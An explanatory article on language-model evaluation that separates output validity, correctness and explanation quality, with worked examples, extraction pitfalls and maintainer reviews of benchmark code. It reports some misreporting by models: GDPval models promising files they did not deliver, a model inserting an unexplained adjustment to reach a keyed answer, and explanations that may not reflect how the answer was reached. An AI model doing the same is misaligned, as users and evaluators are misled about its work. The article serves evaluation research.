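# Scoring validity, correctness and explanation quality separately when evaluating language models

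## What are the three judgements, and why are they different questions?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. To measure how well a model does some kind of work, an evaluator gives it tasks and grades the outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading. Many benchmarks report one number, typically the share of tasks on which the model's answer matched an answer key. An evaluator can also ask whether the output is a usable response to the task, and whether the explanation given with the answer is good.

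An output is *valid* if a grader can accept it, meaning that it is present, complete, readable and in the form the task required. *Correctness* is whether the answer or product, such as a program or spreadsheet, is right, regardless of what the model wrote to support it. An *explanation* is text the model gives a reader to support its answer, such as a justification, a worked solution or a proof. *Explanation quality* covers that text's soundness (whether the steps are true and support the conclusion), completeness, clarity and faithfulness (whether it reports what actually led the model to the answer).

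Published work uses these terms more loosely. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a technical report on testing applications built on language models, Commey (2026) counts an output as correct only if it is accurate and follows valid reasoning. This definition combines the answer with its support, so it leaves no name for a right answer that rests on bad steps. The word "valid" is also ambiguous, because logicians apply it to arguments, while an output that is valid in the sense above can contain a bad argument.

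### One fraction, four outputs

Suppose the task is to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms, explain the working, and put the fraction on the last line. Here are four outputs a model might produce.

- Output A points out that 16 divides both numbers, carries out the two divisions, and ends with 1/4.
- Output B strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves a 1 over a 4, and ends with 1/4.
- Output C explains clearly that both numbers should be divided by 16, gives 64 ÷ 16 as 8, and ends with 1/8.
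- Output D explains the division by 16 without a mistake and then stops, with no fraction on a last line.

The last column of the table shows the mark from a simple program that compares the last line with 1/4.

| Output | Valid? | Correct? | Explanation | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: divides by 16, ends in 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Sound and clear | 1 |
| B: strikes out the sixes, ends in 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Easy to follow, unsound | 1 |
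| C: divides by 16 with a slip, ends in 1/8 | Yes | No | Clear, right method, one false step | 0 |
| D: divides by 16, no last line | No | No answer to grade | Sound and clear | 0 |

The program gives B the same mark as A and D the same mark as C, for an average of 50%. Anyone trying to improve the model would want to know which problem occurred, because each needs a different fix. B needs a different method, C needs more reliable arithmetic (or a calculator), and D may need only a clearer instruction about the last line.

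Output B's digit trick also turns 15/54 into 1/4, but 15/54 equals 5/18. There are 360 proper fractions like these, in which the numerator and denominator are two-digit numbers without zeros and the numerator's last digit is the denominator's first. Striking out the shared digit preserves the value of only four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. An evaluator who happened to put 16/64 on the test would give full marks to a method that fails about 99 times in 100.

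Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, call such a case a silent reasoning failure. In their example, a model is asked for a shopkeeper's profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. It computes 55 − 40 as 10, adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment", and outputs $15, which matches the key. The paper proposes a framework and has no results yet. It uses one yes-or-no variable for whether the derivation is sound and another for whether the answer matches the key. This gives four possible outcomes, which an accuracy score reduces to two. One of the four, which the paper labels extraction failure, still covers two different errors. A model that derives 1/4 and then writes 1/8 has given a wrong answer, while Output D has given no answer at all. Separating these errors requires a third judgement, on validity.

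### What each verdict is for

Validity is whether the recipient of an output can use it or grade it. The recipient is often another program. Commey gives the example of a system that extracts data from invoices and must return it in JSON, a strict format for structured data. The model finds the right total, $500, but adds a friendly opening sentence and some formatting marks, so the receiving software rejects the output. A person could have read the total easily, so validity depends on what the task asked for as well as what the text contains. Some invalid outputs are simply empty. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, warns that a model can use up its allowance of tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) before it produces any visible text, and the customer is still charged. An empty response is a failure, but it is poor evidence about whether the model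 can reduce fractions.

Correctness determines whether a user should rely on a particular answer. Output B is as good as output A for someone who needs only the value of 16/64. This is a fair argument for scoring only correctness when people will use only the answers.

Explanation quality matters when someone has to check an answer without a key or wants to know whether the method might work on the next case. A reader of output C can find the slip in seconds and fix it. A reader of output B who knows some arithmetic learns not to trust the model with 15/54. An explanation is less reliable for predicting the next case than for checking this answer, because a model whose explanation describes dividing by 16 may use a different method next time, or may not have used that method this time.

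Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, propose that evaluators collect both a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and its justification for that answer. They argue that a poor justification for a right choice exposes a gap in knowledge, and that a strong justification for a wrong choice may deserve partial credit on subjective questions. Their sample item asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The model picks "fuel" but then accurately explains that they are all forms of energy.

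Gaps of this kind can be very large. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, scored the final selection and the reasoning steps separately for five models, on 300 school mathematics problems and 300 deduction problems. In a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems where the right option was always "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.00% of the problems but selected that option only 16.67% of the time. Gemma 7B showed the opposite pattern on deduction questions whose right answer was "True", selecting correctly 99.33% of the time but reasoning correctly on only 30.67%. When the right answer was "False", it selected correctly only 19.00% of the time, so it seems to have been answering "True" more or less regardless of the question. These models are long out of date and their rates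 are little guide to current ones, but the results still show why separate scores are useful, since either score alone would have badly misdescribed both models.

### Who or what does the grading

A program can usually check whether an output is valid. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests how models assign responsibility and blame, an output is valid if the evaluating software can extract exactly one label from "no", "low", "medium" and "high". Of all outputs, 98.49% were valid, and the agreement scores exclude the rest. Commey notes that such structural checks often run before anyone looks at meaning. This order makes sense because a grader has to find an answer before comparing it with a key.

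To judge correctness, the grader needs something to compare the answer against. For 16/64, a few lines of code can compare it with a reference answer. For software, the standard is commonly a set of tests that the program must pass. Where there is no reference answer or test, the grader relies on an expert's opinion.

Explanations are harder to grade because two good ones may have almost no sentences in common. The graders are usually experts or an LLM judge, a language model that grades model outputs. Either may use a rubric, a written list of criteria with levels or points. Song and colleagues judged that no program could grade the reasoning, and trained three students to do it, passing the reasoning only if every step was right. Cost largely explains why so many benchmarks grade only the answer. Commey roughly estimates that grading a thousand outputs costs one cent with exact matching,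 $10 to $50 with an LLM judge and $1,000 or more with human graders.

Experts can also give both verdicts on the same output. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025) tested models on life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal. Reviewers rated scientific accuracy from 1 to 4, then separately rated how well the model had explained its response. For the second rating, they were instructed to ignore whether the citations were correct. The instructions did not mention ignoring the accuracy rating they had just given. Whether graders can do that, even when told to, is a separate question from how the two judgements are defined.

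### Two-tier tests

Science educators built tests around this distinction decades before language models existed. In 1971 Tamir proposed multiple-choice questions that drew their wrong options from known student misconceptions and required students to justify their choice. The two-tier test turns the justification into a second multiple-choice question. In *Assessment of students' conceptual understandings in science*, Treagust and Chandrasegaran trace this format to Treagust's work of 1988. Students choose an answer in the first tier and a reason for it in the second, usually from four options. One option is the accepted reason, and the others are reasons that researchers have collected from interviews, students' free-form explanations and earlier studies.

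Treagust, in *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching, learning* *and retention*, gives an item for students aged 14 to 16. It states that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can serve as a heat-resistant lining for furnaces, and asks whether this is true. It is, and half of all blind guessers will get that far. The student then has to choose why:

- the lattice resembles that of silicon;
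- the covalent bonds between the atoms are strong;
- the forces between the molecules are weak;
- strong ionic forces hold the lattice together.

The last is the accepted reason. A student who picks "true" because of strong covalent bonds has the right answer for the wrong reason. Students get credit only if they answer both tiers correctly, which cuts the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to one in eight. The larger benefit is that their choices show what they misunderstand. Treagust reports that 915 Year 10 students took a 19-item test on chemical analysis after finishing the topic, and their answers revealed 18 misconceptions, each shared by at least a tenth of them.

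Later versions also asked students to rate their confidence. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) describes a three-tier test, which adds one confidence rating, and a four-tier test, which has separate ratings for the answer and the reason. A confidence rating cannot replace the reason, because a student may be quite sure of a correct answer for the wrong reason.

In *Two-tier multiple-choice questions for heat and temperature concepts*, Chu et al. (2018) discuss a 2001 study by Griffard and Wandersee, which concluded that the two-tier items it examined measured test-taking skill more than knowledge. Chu et al. reply that the items were designed for a secondary-school curriculum, not a university one, but they took the concern seriously enough to compare ready-made reasons with open-ended ones. A student who picks a reason from a list may only be recognising it.

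A language model can write its own reason instead of choosing one from a menu, but someone then has to grade free text. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) gives some evidence that a model can do this grading, at least for short answers in school-style physics. A model graded students' written answers together with their explanations, and its results differed from those of human graders by 0 to 3% on whether a student was completely correct (right claim, right explanation). It also identified students who had based a correct claim on an incorrect explanation, and whom an ordinary multiple-choice question would probably have passed.

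### An explanation is not a reasoning trace

Many current models write a good deal of text, called the *reasoning trace*, while working towards an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) represents an output as a trace, enclosed between two markers, followed by a final answer. If the task asks for an explanation, it belongs to the second part, with the answer. In its trace for 16/64, a model might halve both numbers, consider striking out the sixes, drop the idea and then try dividing both by 16. The explanation that follows might be the two tidy lines of output A. It would be a mistake to mark the explanation down for false starts that no reader was meant to see, or to assume that the tidy lines record how the model reached its answer.

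*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives a functional reason for keeping the two apart. Training shapes the final answer so that a person or another system can read it as the solution, but the trace only has to help the model reach that answer. The paper compares the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word each time. That person would write whatever was useful after the next reset, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would leave most of the mental work off the board. The paper also describes a program that computes each Catalan number (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the ones before it. The program needs the first five numbers to get 42, but they don't explain how it computed 42.

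Text that is very good for producing right answers can be rather bad for showing a person why they are right. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on questions about events that overlap in time, using several kinds of supporting text. Raw traces from DeepSeek R1 gave the best accuracy in three of the four models. The researchers also showed the texts to 100 people, 25 for each kind, who rated the raw traces lowest. Readers gave the raw traces 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, compared with 4.54 for summaries of the same traces and 4.28 for explanations written after the fact.

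Traces are also hard to grade because outsiders often cannot see them. OpenAI does not release the raw reasoning of its models and offers an optional summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states that the visible text is never the raw trace, that a different model writes the summary, and that many models omit it by default. Its sample request asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the same calculation that finds the 16 in 16/64. The summary is a few terse lines of division, and the response then explains the method again in full sentences under a heading. The tested model wrote that explanation for a reader, but an outside evaluator who grades the summary is grading another model's writing.

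## What makes an output valid, and how should invalid ones be counted?

Evaluation software usually looks for an answer in a series of checks, and an output that fails an early check goes no further.

### From an empty reply to a complete one

The software first checks whether it received any output. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), which tests small models on mathematics, records a "hard failure" when a request times out, crashes or returns nothing. The server may be at fault, so it makes sense to resend the request before counting the failure against the model.

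A valid output must also be complete. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, describes how running out of tokens produces misleading scores. The evaluator copies a token cap from a setup for models that answer straight away, the model runs out of tokens while reasoning, and it gets zero for a problem it might have solved. The guide advises checking how many attempts hit the cap before trusting a score, and rerunning with a higher cap if a meaningful share did. That is good advice unless the cap is part of the task, as it is when a customer will pay for only 500 tokens per answer and needs to know how often the model finishes within that limit.

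The output must also have the form the task asked for. JSON has to parse, programs have to compile, and First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, requires files that compile. Tasks can set further limits, such as a maximum length or a list of permitted answers. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a test of deduction, permits only "True", "False" and "Indeterminate".

An output can pass all these checks and still contain no answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) forced GPT-5.4 nano to write its solutions to competition problems in XML, another strict format for structured data. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as an instruction to proceed by algebra. Its accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 88.9% when it could write freely.

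### Picking out the answer

The last check is whether the software can extract the answer from the surrounding text. The simplest method uses a delimiter, a marker that the prompt tells the model to put before or around its answer. If the delimiter is missing, the software can try a list of patterns. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) gives such a list for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. The software looks for a number after four hash signs, then in a box, then after "the answer is". If all of these fail, it takes the last number that stands on its own. The whole list failed on fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K outputs.

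That figure can hide extraction errors, because the last pattern will match something in almost any arithmetic. Suppose a model reduces 16/64, writes "this gives 1/4", and then checks its work with "1/4 × 64 = 16". The software extracts the last number, 16, and marks a right answer wrong. The output still counts as valid, so the validity rate doesn't reveal the error.

Fallback patterns can also find an answer where there is none. The software in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* looks for one of the four permitted labels in a box and otherwise takes the last label word anywhere in the output. One of the labels is "no", so the software would count a response that broke off after "there was no warning" as a valid answer of "no". Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, guard against a similar mistake on multiple-choice questions by accepting an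 option letter only after a phrase such as "answer is", rather than treating every stray "A" as a choice.

Small formatting differences also cause extraction errors. *ABCD* (2026) tries four patterns in turn to extract multiple-choice answers, and attributes the remaining failures mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines an extractor for mathematics problems in several languages. The extractor treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so it would read 1.000, the German way of writing one thousand, as 1.

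Another language model can extract the answers. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a model converted each raw response into a standard form before grading. *LogicSkills* tested this step by having a second model compare 100 responses with the extracted answers, and it flagged five as possibly unfaithful. A person reviewed those five and ten others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. In the clear error, the response changed its answer partway through and the extractor kept the old one. An error rate of 1 or 2% is good, though the person checked only 15 of the 100 cases.

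Pattern matching can be far less accurate than that. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer, on 15 sets of questions. It compared pattern-based scores with scores from an LLM judge that had agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On mathematics problems with free-form answers, Llama-3 70B got the format wrong more than 60% of the time. Its pattern-based score was 30.4 points below its score from the judge, which lowered its ranking by about 13 places. Failed extraction accounted for 29.0 of those points. Llama-3 8B, a much smaller model from the same family, lost only 5.4 points.

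Even after the software extracted an answer, it could fail to match that answer to the key. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, nearly all of them at this stage. Good software reduces such losses by first converting answers to a common form, so that 0.25 matches 1/4 and a unit or currency sign doesn't prevent a match.

### Three ways to count invalid outputs

Once some outputs have failed the checks, the evaluator can exclude them, count them as wrong, or report them as a category of their own. The choice can decide which model comes out ahead. If a correct output must first be valid, then

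overall accuracy = share of outputs that are valid × accuracy among valid outputs.

Suppose two models attempt the same 1,000 items.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 980 | 800 |
| Correct outputs | 686 | 600 |
| Accuracy among valid outputs | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy with invalid outputs counted as wrong | 68.6% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy if every invalid output hid a right answer | 70.6% | 80.0% |

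Y leads by five points if the evaluator excludes invalid outputs, and X leads by 8.6 if the evaluator counts them as wrong. The last row allows for extraction errors. With that allowance, X's true accuracy is between 68.6% and 70.6%, and Y's is between 60% and 80%. X is still ahead if fewer than 86 of Y's 200 invalid outputs contained a correct answer that the evaluator failed to extract, and Y is ahead if more than 106 did. Reading a random sample of those 200 would usually show which model is more accurate.

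Knowing why the outputs were invalid also narrows the range. An output that breaks off before giving an answer cannot contain a correct one. If 150 of Y's invalid outputs broke off this way, Y could have at most 650 correct, or 65.0%, and X would be ahead. This is a strong reason to record the causes separately, even when the headline score counts every invalid output as wrong.

If invalid outputs are excluded, reading 75% as Y's accuracy on the whole test assumes that Y would have got the missing 200 questions right as often as the other 800. That is doubtful when a token cap made the outputs invalid. In their experiments on formats, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that the length of a model's trace depended mainly on how difficult the question was. Hard questions are therefore the most likely to hit the cap, and excluding them makes the test easier. Exclusion also means that two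 models with invalid outputs on different questions are scored on different sets of questions.

Published studies use all three treatments:

- *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes the 1.51% of outputs it cannot read.
- Şenol and colleagues score a response as incorrect if their software cannot extract an answer.
- *More Accurate or More Efficient?* also counts such responses as incorrect, but keeps separate labels for wrong answers, failed extractions and hard failures.
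- *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* leaves truncated outputs out of its accuracy figures and reports them separately. It has another label for prompts too long for the model to take in, where the failure comes before the model has written a word.

Excluding 1.51% of outputs can change the overall average by at most about 1.5 points, so whether to exclude them hardly matters for that average, though it may matter for individual models. All outputs from InternLM2.5-1.8B, a small model, were valid when the researchers asked it to judge blame directly, but only 81.61% were valid when they asked it to give a first answer and then reflect on it. The researchers report these rates for every model and warn that a high agreement score does not show that a model reliably gives answers that can be evaluated.

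For a small test, the best approach may be to read every response that the scoring software marks wrong. *GEMS* (2026) did this with 50 GSM8K problems. Reviewers gave credit when the software had missed a clearly stated correct answer, and counted an error when the model had run out of tokens before giving a final answer. This would be slow for thousands of outputs, but a random sample would still show how often the software was at fault.

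### Answers that never arrive

Unfinished answers can make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,466 questions with images, taken from Korean examinations and competitions. The researchers tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-32B, one of which writes out a long reasoning trace before answering. They then sampled 25 mathematics and statistics questions that only the ordinary version had answered correctly. In 18 of the 25, the reasoning version's work was not obviously worse, and it had often developed a plausible or partly correct solution but stopped before stating a full final answer.

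This sample is small and covers only questions the ordinary version got right, so it doesn't show what share of all errors came from unfinished answers. The reasoning version still scored higher overall in these subjects, with 49.93% against 43.91%. In most of the sampled mathematics cases, the fault lay in the last step, while similar reversals in engineering and natural sciences more often came from misunderstanding the problem. From the scores alone, a reader would conclude that extra reasoning had led the model astray in all of these cases.

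In the same study, human annotators read 100 outputs from each of six models. They found no complete final answer in 1% of the outputs from GPT-5 mini and 51% of those from a two-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They also recorded whether the extracted answer matched what the model had written, so that they could distinguish extraction errors from model errors, which isn't possible with a single judgment of correctness.

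Answers still need to be extracted before an LLM judges them. The judge in this study agreed with the human graders 92.1% of the time when given only the extracted answer, but 74.2% when given the full response. On outputs with no complete answer, its accuracy fell from 98% to 67%. A long, partly correct solution seems to make it harder for a judge to detect that the answer is missing.

### Is a format failure a real failure?

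How to count an invalid output depends on what the recipient wants to do with it. A company whose software reads the line after "Final answer:" would find that line missing or malformed in most of Llama-3 70B's mathematics outputs. For that company, the model's low score is accurate, and a higher score from a judge that overlooks the format would be misleading. For a researcher who wants to know how much mathematics the model can do, the low score is misleading because it understates the model's ability by 30 points.

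Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not affect measurements of factual knowledge, mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. Their argument is persuasive for a benchmark that claims to measure mathematics. It is weaker for a test of a whole application, where a format error can make an output useless even if its content is correct. For example, a model that extracts the correct invoice total but returns unreadable JSON has not done the job. An output can also pass a format check and still be unfit for use.

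One test can serve both users if the evaluator applies both a strict extractor and a lenient one. The strict score estimates how often the company's software will receive a correct answer it can read. The lenient score is closer to the share of problems the model can solve, and the gap between the two scores shows how much a better prompt or a repair step might gain.

### Refusals and "not attempted"

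A model may also decline to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by refusing the request as harmful. Such a response can be complete and readable, so it should not be grouped with crashes and truncated text. Whether it is valid depends on whether the task allowed it. If the prompt demanded only a number, "I don't know" is not in the required form.

An answer of "Indeterminate" on a logic problem is a claim that the premises do not settle the question, and that claim can be right or wrong. An extractor that treats "this cannot be determined" as a refusal would discard a valid answer.

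*Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses a grading prompt from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to sort responses into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", then counts the last two as wrong. This is reasonable for measuring how many questions a model can answer, but it hides how often the answers a model does give are correct, which matters to users. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first answers the other 400 incorrectly, while the second answers 100 incorrectly and declines to answer 300. Both score 60%, but 85.7% of the answers the second model gives are correct, compared with 60% for the first.

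If only attempted questions are scored, a model could answer one easy question, decline the rest and score 100%. An alternative is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of *c* points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, guessing raises the average score whenever the model has any chance of being right. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points the threshold is 75%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so evaluators will not all choose the same one. If they report the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, readers can calculate the score for any penalty.

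Evaluators should count refusals on grounds of harm separately from "I don't know" responses, because a model that refuses a chemistry question may be able to answer it correctly.

### Do strict formats make answers worse?

Requiring a format may affect whether an answer is right, as well as whether the grader can read it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick define the "format tax" as a model's accuracy when it writes freely minus its accuracy when it has to follow a format. They tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, requiring them to write in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of 144 comparisons and rose significantly in four.

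Accuracy was 61.5% for free writing and 57.3% when a format was required but not enforced. The graders gave credit for a right answer even if the format was broken, so unreadable outputs do not explain the loss. The researchers also tried enforcing the format with software that blocked every token that would have broken the rules. This raised the share of outputs in the required format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy did not improve, going from 57.3% to 55.7%.

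The average loss in mathematics was 10.1 points with pattern-based scoring but 6.6 with an LLM judge, so about a third of the apparent loss came from answer-extraction errors.

Newer closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy when the prompt merely asked for a format. But Fan (2026) found in *Capacity, Not Format* that JSON cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. The two studies used different prompts, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick asked for two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's prompt was 1,774 characters long and also required fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of the steps. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to running out of tokens. If so, incomplete outputs caused most of the loss,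 and a higher token cap would have prevented much of it.

Truncation does not explain every loss. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points in Fan's tests, and the loss remained when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and no output was cut short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost essentially nothing. Fan concludes that a format does harm when a model is already working near its limit. This is plausible but hard to use for prediction, because Haiku and Sonnet scored almost the same without JSON and only Haiku scored worse with it. Fan also reports a drop from 96.2% to 91.0% for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on competition problems, but that is a difference of seven answers out of 133.

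Researchers also disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick attribute the loss mainly to the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting JSON lowered scores only slightly, while enforcing it reduced them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. It used 200 GSM8K problems, which are easy for current models, and Fan also found no significant effect from formats on GSM8K. The easy problems may explain why the request had little effect there, but they do not explain Llama's 25-point drop. Fan also cites an analysis by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

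The evidence indicates that requiring a specific output format lowers accuracy for some models on some tasks, especially smaller models on hard problems, but it provides no general figure for correcting scores. An evaluator can measure the loss directly by running the same items without the format requirement. If the loss is large, the model can answer freely first and convert its answer to the required format afterwards. In *The Format Tax*, doing this in two separate requests significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

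## How often is work that passes a correctness check unfit to use?

So far, a valid output has meant one that a grader can accept for grading. People who commission work have a higher standard, which is whether they would accept the result and use it. Software is the easiest place to measure how often correct work falls short of that standard, because automated tests already check the code and project maintainers routinely decide which changes to accept.

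### What maintainers turn down

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that developers reported and later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The model passes if its change makes a set of hidden tests succeed without breaking tests that already passed. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept such changes.

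Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 changes by five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers decided whether to merge each change (add it to the project's main code) or request revisions, without being told who or what had written it. The main analysis counted any change that failed the tests as rejected.

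Maintainers' reviews are partly a matter of taste, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The automated scores need no adjustment because all the human changes passed the tests.

Acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated pass rate after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests about 58% of the time, while maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after adjustment. METR summarizes the result as maintainers not merging roughly half of the changes that pass.

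The baseline is uncertain. It rests on only 47 human changes, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some human changes already in their projects, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. But even a baseline of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points. METR also tried a softer standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still roughly half their automated ones.

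Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the change did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the change damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

A change that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is incorrect, even though it passed the tests. Only the changes rejected for code quality might be correct, so the 24-point gap includes both errors the tests missed and poor-quality code.

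Acceptance rates and reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more core failures among those that had passed the tests. They accepted only slightly more from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although many of Opus 4's changes fell short only on code quality instead of failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

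These differences can change how models rank. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
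| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when scored by the tests but ties for last when scored by the maintainers. The exact figures in minutes are not very reliable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. METR considers only the finding of a large overall overstatement robust.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is hard to tell how much of their gaps came from the project's standards and how much from the reviewer's own strictness.

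METR does not claim that the models had reached a fixed limit, since each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would usually revise after a review. METR expects better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. Reviewers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, though they helped the models by ignoring whether a change came with its own tests. The acceptance rate seemed to improve 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at the best models of their time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap for current models is an open question.

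### An earlier study with five failure labels

METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, and none was ready to merge.

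They checked each change for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | 4 changes that passed the tests | 11 changes that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Inadequate tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other code-quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Failures outside core functionality were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in changes that failed them. Only four changes passed, so this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that the test results did little to predict the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task.

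The much lower 2025 result, zero out of 15, is not directly comparable with the 2026 result because the standards and task sizes differed. The 2025 reviewers counted missing tests and documentation, and the human solutions to their tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample. Both projects also had very high standards. A script meant to be run only once would not need most of what the reviewers found missing.

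Some newer benchmarks grade these qualities directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and specified which faults would stop them merging a change. One task is to write a new function that handles every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later redirects the function's output, the warning will be split in two. The maintainer considers this fault a reason to refuse the change, but an ordinary test of the program's behaviour would miss it.

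When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 49.1% for the same model on a later version, FrontierCode 2.0. The two scores come from different versions of the test, so the difference between them does not measure progress.

### Asking experts for one verdict

Most professional work doesn't come with tests. In two benchmarks, people instead give a single verdict on a finished product, and the reasons for failure are sorted afterwards.

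*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and film editing. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. An update for a 2026 conference, also titled *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2026), reports about 74% for the top model.

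In the original study, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files that they did not deliver. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and excelled on accuracy, but lost mainly on formatting. Claude, which excelled on layout and appearance, came out ahead overall. A company that needs correct calculations and has its own designers might reasonably prefer GPT-5, but it could not tell from the win rate that GPT-5's strength was accuracy.

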